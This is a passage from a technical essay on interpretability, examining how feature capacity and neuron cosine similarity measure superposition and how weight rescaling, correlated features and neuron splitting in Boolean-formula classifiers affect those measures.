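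In a large block, the features can divide the capacity freely, but each feature's squared length must be proportional to its capacity. Small blocks can each have their own scale, which leaves more freedom over lengths, but the capacities in each block must add up to a whole number. The quadratic loss is lowest when squared length is proportional to capacity, so the large block's restriction on lengths does not raise the loss. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that this restriction does constrain the autoencoder, which would explain its small blocks.

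Six equally important features in three dimensions can form three antipodal pairs, or their vectors can lie along the six axes that join opposite corners of an icosahedron. In the first arrangement, each vector has a squared cosine of 1 with its partner and 0 with the other four. In the second, each has a squared cosine of 1/5 with all five others. Each feature's capacity is 1/2 in both arrangements, so the quadratic loss is the same (own calculation). However, a ReLU decoder can remove the negative overlap within an antipodal pair when only one feature is active.

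Block size also matters for interpretation. With antipodal pairs, one can rotate the layer so that each neuron responds to only two features, but no rotation achieves this with the icosahedron. One has to look at the feature overlaps in WᵀW to tell which case applies, because the individual capacities don't show it.

### Where other losses allocate differently

If all features are equally important and κ is above 3, the quadratic model gives each a capacity of m/d. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found a different outcome in the ReLU autoencoder. They trained it on 10,000 statistically identical features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow layers, the features split into a represented group, with vectors of substantial length, and a group with vectors close to zero. The represented group always had more than m features, so the layer was in superposition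 while it left many equally important features unrepresented. In wider layers, all features had vectors of nearly equal length.

In their explanation, ignoring a feature adds the same loss at every width, while representing it adds loss from interference, which shrinks as the layer widens. Representing every feature becomes worthwhile at a width roughly proportional to Ē log(d/Ē), where Ē is the average number of active features. A capacity of 0 in a narrow ReLU autoencoder therefore does not imply that the feature was unimportant, although it would at the optimum of the quadratic model.

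The choice of loss can matter just as much. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. Each feature was active 2% of the time and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 when active, which gives a kurtosis of 90 (own calculation), far above 3. Trained with the usual squared error, the network still computed half the features perfectly and the rest not at all. Trained on the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well, with each feature using five to seven neurons and each neuron contributing to 10 to 12 features.

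The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily, so ignoring a feature adds more to the loss. All the other exponents above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, also led to sharing. High kurtosis is therefore not sufficient for superposition outside the quadratic model. Shi and colleagues likewise note in their survey that the threshold applies to one loss with independent features, not to sparse data in general.

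### Reading the capacities

An optimal layer in the quadratic model always has a total capacity of m, so the importance and sparsity of the features affect only how the layer divides that capacity among them. If the five features in the worked example were active on every input, their kurtosis would be 1.8 and their capacities would be 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 instead of 1, 5/9, 1/3, 1/9 and 0 (own calculation). A total below m would indicate that the layer had not reached the optimum or that its loss does not follow this model. Kong and colleagues nevertheless sum the capacities into a single score.

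The neuron cosine is no better as a measure of superposition here. Rotating all the feature vectors together leaves the output unchanged, as in the toy autoencoder, but here it can give the cosine any value between −1/3 and 1/3 in the layer without superposition, and between −1/7 and 1/7 in the layer with superposition (own calculations).

The individual capacities are much more informative. For a sharing feature, one can invert the allocation rule to recover its importance:

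v_i = λ((κ − 3)C_i + 2)/(κ − 1)

With κ = 9 and λ = 6, a capacity of 1/3 gives an importance of 3, as in the table. In this example, a capacity of 0 implies only that the importance is at most 1.5, and a capacity of 1 only that it is at least 6 (own calculations). Inferring importance from capacity requires a known loss, which is the obstacle to using the theory on other networks.

A reader of the authors' forum post about the paper asked whether changing the marginal returns could stop a network from being polysemantic. Kshitij Sachan, a co-author, replied that increasing returns would do this, but that they had no "generic technique to define capacity" across architectures and loss functions, so he saw no obvious way to add a suitable penalty to the loss.

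Later work has extended the capacity formula more than the theory behind it. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* applies the formula to each layer of a trained feed-forward network. Ivanov and colleagues also measure how much of each feature vector's squared length lies along each eigenvector of WWᵀ, which shows whether a feature belongs to a single block or is spread over several. Both calculations work for any weight matrix whose feature vectors are known, but neither gives the marginal value of capacity under a new loss.

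Shi and colleagues instead define measures by how well a decoder can recover the features, which requires specifying the data distribution and the decoder each time. Sachan's penalty would need a general rule for how a network's loss responds to the capacity of each feature, and that rule is still missing.

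## Changes to the weights that move one measure and not the other

In the toy models of the last two sections, rescaling a single neuron changes the outputs, because neither model has separate output weights. Most networks have them, including the classifiers to which Kong and colleagues apply both measures, so different matrices W can produce the same outputs. Each change below starts from a small layer without superposition and adds none, but still moves at least one of the two measures.

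### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

If two neurons have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), the two feature vectors are also (1, 1) and (1, −1), so they are perpendicular. Total capacity is 2 and the neuron cosine is 0.

Halving the second neuron's input weights and doubling its output weights leaves its contribution to the next layer unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. If the neuron has a bias, that must be halved too, as *Path-conditioned training* (2026) specifies. *Flat oceans* (2026) notes that the same symmetry holds for leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, and for whole channels of a convolutional network. It does not hold for GeLU.

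The neurons' weights are now (1, 1) and (0.5, −0.5). They are still perpendicular, so their cosine remains 0. But the feature vectors have become (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), with a dot product of 0.75 and a squared length of 1.25. Each capacity is 1.25²/(1.25² + 0.75²), or about 0.74, and the total falls from 2 to 1.47. With a factor of one tenth instead of one half, it falls to 1.02 (own calculations). The total falls because each feature's readout, as implied by the capacity formula, now picks up some of the other feature. A linear decoder that inverts W still recovers both features exactly, so no information has been lost.

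The scale of a trained neuron depends partly on its initial weights. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, considers a neuron with output weight a and an input weight vector of norm r. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, a² − r² stays constant during training.

Wang trained a network of eight neurons to match a single target neuron. All eight started with the same direction and the same contribution to the output. When their scales also matched, they all learned the target direction and contributed equally to the output. When one neuron started with a large output weight and a short input vector, and the other seven started with small output weights and long input vectors, that one neuron learned the target and the contributions of the others shrank to zero. Both networks converged to the same predictions.

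In the second network, a² − r² was 32 for the successful neuron and −32 for the seven useless ones. The successful neuron therefore ends with an input vector of length 0.18, and each useless one with a vector of length about 5.7 (own calculation from Wang's formulas). Any capacity computed from these input weights would mostly reflect neurons that do nothing.

Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights of both layers, shrinks the difference between a² and r² exponentially. Kong and colleagues use such a penalty with a coefficient of only 0.00001, and add a smaller penalty on the absolute values of the first layer's weights alone. They also train with the Adam optimiser, which does not conserve a² − r². It is therefore hard to tell what set the scales of their neurons.

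### Changing the units of an input

In the earlier example with neurons (1, 1) and (1, −1), measuring feature 1 in units twice as large halves its values. Its weights must then double to give the same outputs, so the neurons become (2, 1) and (2, −1). The feature vectors, now (2, 2) and (1, −1), are still perpendicular, so total capacity is still 2, but the neuron cosine rises from 0 to (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Multiplying feature 1's weights by s instead of 2 gives a cosine of (s² − 1)/(s² + 1), which can take any value between −1 and 1 (own calculations).

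Capacity is unaffected here only because the features don't overlap. In the three-feature matrix from the first section, doubling feature 3's vector lowers the total capacity from 1.67 to 1.29 (own calculation). Capacity equals a squared correlation only if every feature has variance 1, and that condition also fixes each feature's units.

In a deep network, each layer's inputs are the outputs of the previous layer's neurons, so rescaling a neuron changes the units of one of the next layer's inputs. This harmless change can lower total capacity in one layer and shift the neuron cosine in the next.

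Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) warned about this problem in recommender systems in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* Their models learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict interactions from the dot products of user and item vectors. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by some number and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by that number leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items. When the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, some combination of these rescalings makes the cosine between any two different items 0.

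Training leaves the scaling arbitrary if the penalty is on the product of the two matrices. Separate penalties on each matrix, similar to weight decay, fix the scaling and leave only a rotation free, which doesn't change cosines. Steck and colleagues add that even a unique scaling may not be the one that best reflects similarity.

Bouhsine (2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*) replied that the training objective is at fault. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because stretching an axis has already changed their directions. Bouhsine recommends holding them at unit length during training, and gives a proof that this removes the freedom to rescale axes. The proof does not account for changes along different axes that cancel in their effect on length. For example, stretching the first axis and shrinking the second can turn the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) into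 (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). All four have length 1, but the cosine between the pair rises from 0 to 0.5 (own calculation). No such rescaling exists when the vectors are numerous and varied enough, so the recommendation is still sound for most learned embeddings.

Language models have the same freedom in their normalisation layers. Each layer subtracts the mean of its input coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. Weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1) with gains of 2 and 1 on the two coordinates are equivalent to weights of (2, 1) and (2, −1) with gains of 1, but the cosine is 0 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, so cosines between the stored weights can mislead. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) therefore "fold" the gains into the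 weights, multiplying each column of W by its gain, before computing any cosines.

Both papers then subtract the mean from each row, since the normalisation has already removed the corresponding direction from the input. This can reverse the sign of the cosine. For example, neurons with folded weights (5, 4, 3) and (3, 4, 5) have a cosine of 0.92, but after centring they are (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), with a cosine of −1 (own calculation). *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) points out that folding can't absorb the division by the standard deviation, which varies with the input. But that division scales all coordinates equally, so it changes neither measure.

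### Duplicating a neuron

Copying the first of two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and halving the output weights of both copies, leaves the function unchanged. The three pairwise cosines between neurons are then 1, 0 and 0, so the mean rises from 0 to 0.33. The feature vectors become (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular, so total capacity remains 2 (own calculations). The higher mean cosine reflects redundancy, since the layer now has more neurons than it needs for two features.

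Averaging can also hide duplicates. If a layer has eight perpendicular neurons and an exact copy of each is added, the mean cosine over all pairs is only 0.067.

Capacity does change if the copied neuron responds to several features. Copying (1, 1) in the layer with neurons (1, 1) and (1, −1) lowers the total from 2 to 1.8, because two copies affect the overlaps between features as much as a single neuron √2 times as long. Dividing the input and output weights of both copies by √2 keeps the function and every capacity the same as before the copying, while the cosine between the copies is still 1 (own calculations). Training can also produce such copies. In Wang's first network, all eight neurons end up pointing in the same direction, so every cosine is 1 even though there is only one feature to learn.

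Duplication is one of several function-preserving changes that *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) applied to ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits. Another is adding a neuron with arbitrary input weights and zero output weights. For example, adding a neuron with input weights (3, 3) to a pair with input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) lowers total capacity from 2 to 1.10 and raises the mean cosine from 0 to 0.47 (own calculations). Both changes would suggest more superposition. Neither formula includes the output weights, so both measures change even though the new neuron has no effect on the network's output.

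Networks that compute the same function can differ in how sensitive they are to noise in their weights. When Braun and colleagues added random noise to the weights, test error rose faster in the rescaled, padded and duplicated networks than in the originals. It rose more slowly in the duplicated networks than in the other two kinds because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

### Averaging signed cosines

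Let u_1 to u_n be the neurons' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. The squared length of their sum, ‖Σu‖², consists of n ones, from each vector's product with itself, and n(n − 1) cosines between distinct vectors, with each pair counted twice. The mean signed cosine is therefore

(‖Σu‖² − n) / (n(n − 1))

For n neurons, the mean pairwise cosine similarity depends only on the length of the sum of their unit-normalized weight vectors, which reflects how strongly the neurons share a common direction. It is lowest, at −1/(n − 1), when the vectors sum to zero.

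A layer's neurons share a common direction if their weights are positive on average. If the layer has many inputs and its weights are independent random numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean cosine similarity between neurons is about μ²/(μ² + σ²). This is 0.5 when μ equals σ, even though the neurons have nothing else in common (own calculation).

Neurons that point in opposite directions have negative cosines, which cancel positive ones in the mean. Four neurons with weights (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1) have a mean cosine of 0.33. Reversing the signs of one neuron in each matching pair changes the mean to −0.33. Total capacity is 2 in both cases, because reversing a neuron's signs doesn't change the dot products between feature vectors. Eight neurons along a single line, four pointing each way, have a mean cosine of −0.14. By this measure, they look slightly less entangled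 than eight perpendicular neurons, whose mean cosine is 0 (own calculations).

Absolute or squared cosines prevent this cancellation, but the sign matters for ReLU neurons because reversing a neuron's weights changes what it computes. Two opposite neurons without biases are never active on the same input, yet absolute cosines would count them as overlapping completely. In the quadratic model, reversing a neuron's weights doesn't change the output, so there is no reason to keep the sign.

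The mean squared cosine also has a minimum that depends on the size of the layer. Shi and colleagues give the classical bound for feature vectors, which also applies to neurons. For n unit vectors in k dimensions, with n greater than k, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors add up to at least n(n − k)/k. With 16 neurons and 8 inputs, the mean squared cosine can't fall below 0.067 (own calculation).

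### Which convention removes which problem

The simplest way to correct for neuron rescaling is to scale every row of W to length 1 before computing capacity. This restores the total of 2 in the first example, but it also gives a useless neuron as much influence as a useful one. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) describes normalisation as a decision about what should count as similar, which here means deciding whether a neuron's size should matter.

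Multiplying each row by the length of the neuron's output weight vector keeps that information. In the first example, the halved row (0.5, −0.5) is multiplied by 2 and returns to (1, −1), while the row of a neuron with no output becomes zero. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which presents a method for removing neurons, similarly multiplies the variance of a neuron's activation by the squared length of its output weights, because rescaling the neuron changes the variance but not this product.

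Multiplying each column by the standard deviation of its input removes the effect of the input's units. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the cosine between two neurons then equals the correlation between their values before the ReLU and any bias (own derivation). Scaling columns to length 1 also removes the effect of units, but it treats a feature with a tiny vector as if the layer represented it fully.

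The order of these steps matters. Neurons with weights (1, 2) and (2, −1) have a total capacity of 2 whatever the units. If one doubles the first column and then scales the rows to length 1, the total drops to 1.78 (own calculation). One should therefore put the inputs in standard deviations first and normalise the rows second. The following table gives the changes that can move each version of the measures:

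| Measure | Rescaling a neuron | Changing input units | Duplicating a neuron | Reversing a neuron's signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total capacity, inputs standardised, then rows normalised | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mean signed cosine | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean absolute or squared cosine | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean absolute or squared cosine, inputs standardised | No | No | Yes | No |

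None of these conventions deals with duplicates. For that, one has to merge copies into a single neuron before computing either measure.

Whitening is a more drastic convention, which transforms a layer's activations so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Cain (2026) discusses it in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* as a way to fix the coordinates of a hidden layer. Cain applied invertible linear maps to the last hidden layer of trained networks and adjusted the classifier's weights to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between the activations for different inputs shifted by an average of 0.13 in a network trained on small images of digits and 0.05 in one trained on photographs.

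Such maps are possible only after the ReLU. Before it, the general function-preserving changes are positive rescaling and reordering of neurons, which *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes. Reordering affects neither measure. Whitening would also be unsuitable here. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, it applies the same stretching as the alternative capacity of Scherlis and colleagues, so neither measure could distinguish between two layers of the same width and full row rank (own calculation).

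## Correlated features, where overlap can help

The previous section showed that changing a layer's weights can change the measures even when the layer still computes the same thing. Two layers can also have identical capacities even though one conveys its features perfectly and the other conveys nothing, because the harm from overlap depends on which features occur together.

### Two features in one neuron

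In the first section, two features shared one neuron with opposed weights, W = [1, −1]. The weights can also be aligned, W = [1, 1], so that the neuron's value is f_1 + f_2 instead of f_1 − f_2. Each feature's capacity is 1/2 either way, because the formula squares the dot product.

If the two features always have the same value, halving the aligned neuron's value returns both exactly, while the opposed neuron is always 0 and stores nothing. If the features are never active together, they cannot cancel out, so the ReLU decoder from the first section reads the opposed neuron without error. The aligned neuron then shows that one of them is active, but not which. The table gives the R² that the best decoder reaches when each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active on 5% of inputs (own calculations):

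| How the features occur | Capacity of each | R², aligned weights | R², opposed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Independently | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Never together | 1/2 | 0.47 | 1 |

If the features have equal variance and correlation r, the best linear decoder has an R² of (1 + r)/2 when the weights are aligned and (1 − r)/2 when they are opposed (own calculation). Both values equal the capacity of 1/2 only when r = 0, the condition under which Scherlis and colleagues showed that capacity is a squared correlation.

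The neuron cosine needs at least two neurons, but it doesn't depend on the data either. Neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 even when the two features, and therefore the two neurons, always have the same value.

Elhage and colleagues trained toy autoencoders on correlated features and found that the network places these features in perpendicular directions if it has room. With less room, it puts them side by side, and with even less, it merges them into one direction. Features that are never active together tend to get vectors that point in opposite directions.

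In one experiment, six features in two dimensions formed three pairs. The two features in a pair were always active together, but their values were independent. On very sparse data, the vectors formed a hexagon with paired features next to each other, and on denser data each pair gradually merged. Every capacity is 1/3 and the neuron cosine is 0 both in a regular hexagon and when each pair merges completely, with the three shared directions forming a triangle (own calculations). However, the merged layer no longer represents the difference between the values of the two features in a pair.

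### Interference that carries the signal

Merging loses information in that experiment because the members of a pair still vary separately. Prieto and colleagues studied data with more redundancy, where a few underlying directions account for most of the variation in many features.

In the toy autoencoder, the output for feature i before the ReLU is

‖w_i‖²f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j)f_j + b_i

The first term comes from the feature itself, and the sum is interference. If the features, measured from their averages, vary in at most m independent directions, the best linear autoencoder reconstructs every input exactly, and WᵀW is the projection onto those directions. Since the output equals f_i, the interference must equal (1 − ‖w_i‖²)f_i, the part the first term leaves out. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. In the aligned pair, with both weights scaled to 1/√2, half of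 each feature's reconstruction comes from the feature itself and half from its partner.

For such a projection, WWᵀ is the identity matrix, so C_i = ‖w_i‖². The remainder, 1 − C_i, is here the share of the correct output for feature i that the other features provide (own calculation), although it is usually interpreted as the part of a dimension that feature i loses to them.

If a network instead uses a ReLU to filter interference, its squared weights sum to roughly the number of features it represents, as in the earlier toy models. The projection's squared weights sum to m, the number of neurons. With 10,000 features and 200 neurons, the two sums are about 10,000 and 200. Weight decay penalises squared weights, so it favours the projection, especially in narrow layers.

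Prieto and colleagues first tested this on simulated documents containing 12 "months", where neighbouring months tended to appear together. At each width, they trained one autoencoder with a ReLU and one without. Below six neurons, both arranged the months in the circular pattern of the data. From six to ten neurons, the ReLU network arranged them in antipodal pairs instead, while the linear network kept projecting onto the main directions of variation. At 12 neurons, every month had its own direction.

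At six neurons, the ideal versions of both solutions have a total capacity of 6, an average of 1/2 per month, even though the linear network uses the overlaps to reconstruct the months and the ReLU network discards them. The dimensions-per-feature ratio, m/‖W‖², does distinguish them, since it is 1 for the linear network's projection and 1/2 for the ReLU network's antipodal pairs (own calculations).

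### Words in Wikipedia articles

In the main experiments, each sample recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The features were therefore known, but their correlations came from real text. Prieto and colleagues trained the toy ReLU autoencoder on 1,621,198 samples for 20 epochs and kept another 180,133 for validation.

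With 200 neurons, the feature vectors formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, proper names and sports terms. The clusters were weaker with 800 neurons but came back when training included weight decay, as expected from the argument about squared weights. Prieto and colleagues judged the clustering by eye from two-dimensional maps of the vectors, though three mapping methods gave similar clusters.

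In a network with 1,000 neurons, the vectors for the months formed a circle in calendar order. This matches the data, in which January appears with December and February more often than with August. No two month vectors were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. This shows that the overlap did little harm, but not that it helped.

The circle may also have a source other than direct co-occurrence. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that such shapes persist in word embeddings even after removing every sentence in which two months appear together. They prove that the shapes are robust in this way when a hidden variable controls the co-occurrence statistics. For months, that variable could be the season, which also affects which other words appear.

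Better evidence that overlap helps comes from comparing how well the autoencoder reconstructs a word alone and in context. If interference were only noise, the autoencoder would reconstruct a word best when it was the only active feature. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the R² was close to 0 when each word was presented alone but above 0.5 on real validation samples. Context improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the samples that contained it, of "Christmas" also in 81%, and of "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every sample. When "Christmas" was presented alone, its output was 0.2 instead of 1, and words such as "December" raised it.

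When the related words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU keep the output for "Beatles" near zero. The bias also weakens that output when "Beatles" appears in an unusual context. The network relies partly on the related words to reconstruct "Beatles", so it would do badly on text where those correlations did not hold. A low capacity for such a word would correctly indicate that it has little space of its own, but would understate how well the network reconstructs it in ordinary text.

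Prieto and colleagues also found that, in a network with 800 neurons and with an R² of 0.5 as the threshold, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a non-linear one. The remaining 5,405 met neither criterion (own calculation). Overlap with related words does not guarantee good reconstruction, because even words with an R² below 0.3 formed meaningful clusters.

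### The list of features

Correlation also makes it unclear what to count as one feature. As in the first section, one can count inputs that always have the same value separately or as a single feature whose vector is the sum of theirs. The data cannot decide between the two descriptions, but with four such inputs the capacities differ (own calculations, assuming no overlap with other features):

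| Weights of the four inputs | Counted separately | Counted as one feature |
|---|---|---|
| All drive the same neuron, with weight 1 | 1/4 each, total 1 | 1 |
| Each drives a different neuron, with weight 1 | 1 each, total 4 | 1 |
| All drive the same neuron, with weights 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1/4 each, total 1 | 0 |

In the first row, a feature with its own neuron looks like four features in heavy superposition. Counting the inputs separately gives the third row the same capacities, even though its four contributions cancel and the neuron never responds. How inputs are grouped matters for the Boolean tasks of Kong and colleagues, who treat each clause of four inputs as one feature.

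When features are correlated but not identical, no grouping is exact. One could instead treat the principal components of the data as the features, since they are uncorrelated by construction. For example, twelve months spread evenly around a circle in two neurons have a capacity of 1/6 each. If the two neurons hold the top two principal components, then using the components as features gives two capacities of 1 and ten of 0 (own calculations). The superposition disappears without any change to the network. But a principal component of the months is a mixture such as "winter rather than summer", and a researcher may be interested in a single month, such as January.

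Shi and colleagues note in their survey that a method for finding separate directions may count the merging of correlated properties as a failure. Merging is a failure only if the properties were supposed to be separate features.

In some networks, one list of features is clearly better. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on pairs of large US cities to predict the compass direction from one to the other. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated. The network still arranged its city vectors like a map, and a linear decoder predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the two directions that encode the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. Most of the network's performance therefore depends on two features, the coordinates, which can fit in two dimensions without overlap. Counting 1,000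 cities as features instead would indicate severe superposition.

### When overlap is a cost

The usual reading of capacity has a sound basis when features are independent. Shi and colleagues derive the expected error of a linear decoder that reuses W. If the features have mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ, the error is the trace of

(WᵀW − I) Σ (WᵀW − I)

For uncorrelated features with variance 1 and vectors of length 1, this equals the sum of the squared dot products between different features, so every overlap adds to the error. With correlated features, the contributions can cancel or reinforce each other. In the two-feature example with both weights of size 1/√2, uncorrelated features give an error of 1 whether the weights are aligned or opposed. Features that always have the same value give an error of 0 with aligned weights and 2 with opposed weights (own calculations).

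Non-linear decoders can suppress interference, but they cannot turn it into useful evidence if the features are independent. Feature j then carries no information about feature i, so its contribution to the readout of feature i can only add noise. This argument requires full independence, because uncorrelated features can still depend on each other.

In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues and in most of the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the assumption holds because the experimenter generates the features independently. When known features come from real data, researchers can count how often two of them are active on the same input. Two independent features that are each active on 5% of inputs should both be active on 0.25% of them (own calculation). A much higher or lower figure means capacity could misrepresent the effect of their overlap.

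When nobody has a list of features, a researcher can estimate one with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sparse combinations of learned directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the "effective interference" between two such directions as their dot product multiplied by the average product of their activations:

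I_ij = (d_i · d_j) E[z_i z_j]

Here d_i is a learned direction of length 1 and z_i is its activation on a given input. The average product depends on how often both directions are active together and how strongly. It is 0 for two directions that are never active together, however much they overlap. If it were the same for every pair, the effective interference would be proportional to the dot product, so the geometry alone would be enough to compare pairs.

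Positive values mean that the two directions reinforce each other in the reconstruction, which Costa and Tolooshams call constructive. They point out that the sign alone does not determine whether the reconstruction error goes down. A positive value is also not evidence of correlation, because activations that are never negative have a positive average product even when they are independent. Testing for correlation requires comparing the average product with the product of the two averages.

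The result also depends on the autoencoder. In experiments on Pythia-160M, a small language model, Costa and Tolooshams found that more constrained autoencoders reduced the overlap between directions that were active together, while those with biases or separate encoder weights let constructive overlap remain. Low effective interference may therefore come from the design of the autoencoder rather than from the language model.

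## Boolean networks widened without adding weights

In a study presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Kong and colleagues asked whether a network performs better when it has more neurons but no more weights. They computed total capacity and the mean neuron cosine before and after widening to see whether superposition also fell. Their most controlled experiments used Boolean formulas, for which they knew the features because they wrote the formulas.

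### The task

Each example has d inputs, each on or off, divided into non-overlapping groups of four called clauses. A clause is satisfied when all four of its inputs are on. The network has to output 1 if at least one clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise. With eight inputs, the answer is 1 if inputs 1 to 4 are all on or inputs 5 to 8 are all on. Kong and colleagues treat each clause as a feature.

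Half of the examples satisfy the formula. To make one of these, the generator switches on all four inputs of a randomly chosen clause, then switches on other inputs at random until between a quarter and three eighths of all inputs are on. Another quarter of the examples are near misses, made in the same way but with one input of the chosen clause switched off again. The last quarter are random, and the generator discards any that satisfy a clause. Inputs that are on have random values between 3 and 3.5, and inputs that are off have values between 0 and 0.5.

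With 32 inputs there are eight clauses, and each is satisfied in about one example in 16. Fewer than 1% of the positive examples satisfy a second clause (own calculations). As the previous section showed, overlap between features that are never active together can be harmless. The network also only needs to detect whether any clause is satisfied, not which one. The difficulty comes from incomplete clauses. A neuron with equal weights for two clauses receives about the same total from four active inputs in one clause as from two in each, but only the first case satisfies a clause.

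The classifier has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a single output, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability. Kong and colleagues chose a small network to create pressure for superposition. In their main example, however, eight neurons are enough for the eight clauses. Each neuron can have a weight of 1 for the four inputs of one clause, 0 for all other inputs, and a bias of −11. A complete clause contributes at least 12, while three active inputs and one inactive input contribute at most 3 × 3.5 + 0.5 = 11. Each neuron is then positive exactly when its clause is satisfied, and the output only has to detect whether any neuron is positive (own calculation). If a trained network of this size does badly, it is because training did not find such a solution, even though one exists.

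### Splitting the neurons

Fixed parameter expansion turns a trained network into a wider one with the same number of non-zero weights:

1. Train the original network, in which every neuron has a weight for every input. Kong and colleagues call this the dense network.
2. Replace each neuron with α new ones, and divide its input weights among them so that each weight goes to exactly one. A mask holds the other weights of the new neurons at zero.
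3. Give each new neuron a copy of the original neuron's bias and output weight.
4. Remove the smallest weights in the two layers until the total is back to its original value, and continue training with the removed weights held at zero.

A network with eight neurons and 32 inputs has 256 input weights. Widening it with α = 2 spreads these weights over 16 neurons and raises the number of output weights from 8 to 16, so the procedure removes eight weights. This count excludes the biases, which also rise from 8 to 16 (own calculation).

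Unlike duplicating a neuron, splitting one changes the network's function. Suppose a neuron without a bias receives 3 from one half of its inputs and −2 from the other half, so it outputs 1. After the split, one new neuron outputs 3 and the other outputs 0. The network therefore needs further training.

Kong and colleagues divided the weights in two ways. In a clause split, all four inputs of a clause go to the same new neuron. In a random split, each input goes to one of the new neurons at random, as would be necessary if the clauses were unknown. If a random split divides each neuron's 32 inputs equally between two new neurons, a clause has about a 10% chance of staying whole when any one neuron is split. For about 43% of clauses, none of the 16 new neurons receives all four inputs (own calculations).

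The split affects both measures even before retraining. New neurons from the same original neuron share no inputs, so their cosine is 0. The split also changes the Gram matrix WᵀW, which contains the dot products between feature vectors. When two inputs go to different new neurons, their dot product loses the original neuron's contribution. A clause split therefore keeps the products within each clause and removes many of those between clauses. Kong and colleagues give this as the reason splitting should reduce interference.

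In the main example, the dense network trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), and the split networks trained for another 1,000. Some later experiments used 25 epochs before the split and 25 after.

The training procedure in the appendix also includes an optional term that pushes neurons towards being perpendicular by penalizing the difference between WWᵀ and the identity matrix. The listed settings give no strength for this penalty, so it was probably switched off. If it was on, the networks were trained to have a low cosine, and a low cosine would be little evidence of what splitting does.

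### Eight clauses in eight neurons

The dense network classified 78.7% of test examples correctly. With α = 2, the clause split reached 99.4% and the random split 88.7%. The random split improved accuracy by slightly less than half as much as the clause split and made about 19 times as many errors (own calculations). Kong and colleagues describe the 78.7% as the accuracy of the initial dense network but do not say whether that network was trained for the second 1,000 epochs. If it was not, part of both gains could come from longer training.

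They also looked for "codes" in the weights. A code is a set of neurons that share a pattern of positive and negative weights for a feature's inputs. For example, the four inputs of a clause might all have positive weights in neurons 2 and 5 and negative weights in neuron 7. Different clauses can use overlapping sets of neurons, as long as the patterns differ enough. The idea comes from Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, who proposed in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) that one can read what a network computes from the combinatorial structure of its weight matrices, without looking at activations. So far, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit have studied only Boolean functions this way.

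In the dense network, Kong and colleagues found clear codes for four of the eight clauses. After the clause split and retraining, they found clear codes for all eight, and the large entries of the Gram matrix were concentrated in blocks, one for each clause. After the random split, the blocks were weaker, and many codes were divided among new neurons.

### Capacity and cosine as the number of clauses grows

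Kong and colleagues then varied the number of clauses while starting from eight neurons each time. The table gives five of their eight settings, with averages over five trials:

| Clauses (inputs) | Capacity, dense | Capacity, clause split | Capacity, random split | Cosine, dense | Cosine, clause split | Cosine, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (12) | 1.90 | 2.74 | 2.78 | 0.332 | 0.230 | 0.243 |
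| 8 (32) | 3.94 | 6.98 | 6.85 | 0.291 | 0.150 | 0.171 |
| 15 (60) | 5.58 | 10.79 | 10.90 | 0.275 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| 25 (100) | 6.22 | 14.21 | 15.00 | 0.312 | 0.134 | 0.144 |
| 32 (128) | 7.70 | 16.87 | 13.80 | 0.262 | 0.105 | 0.108 |

The paper does not state the expansion factor for these results, but it can be inferred from the last row. Total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons, and 16.87 is more than the 16 neurons that α = 2 would give. The row must therefore come from α = 4, the other factor in the Boolean experiments, and the rest of the table probably does too.

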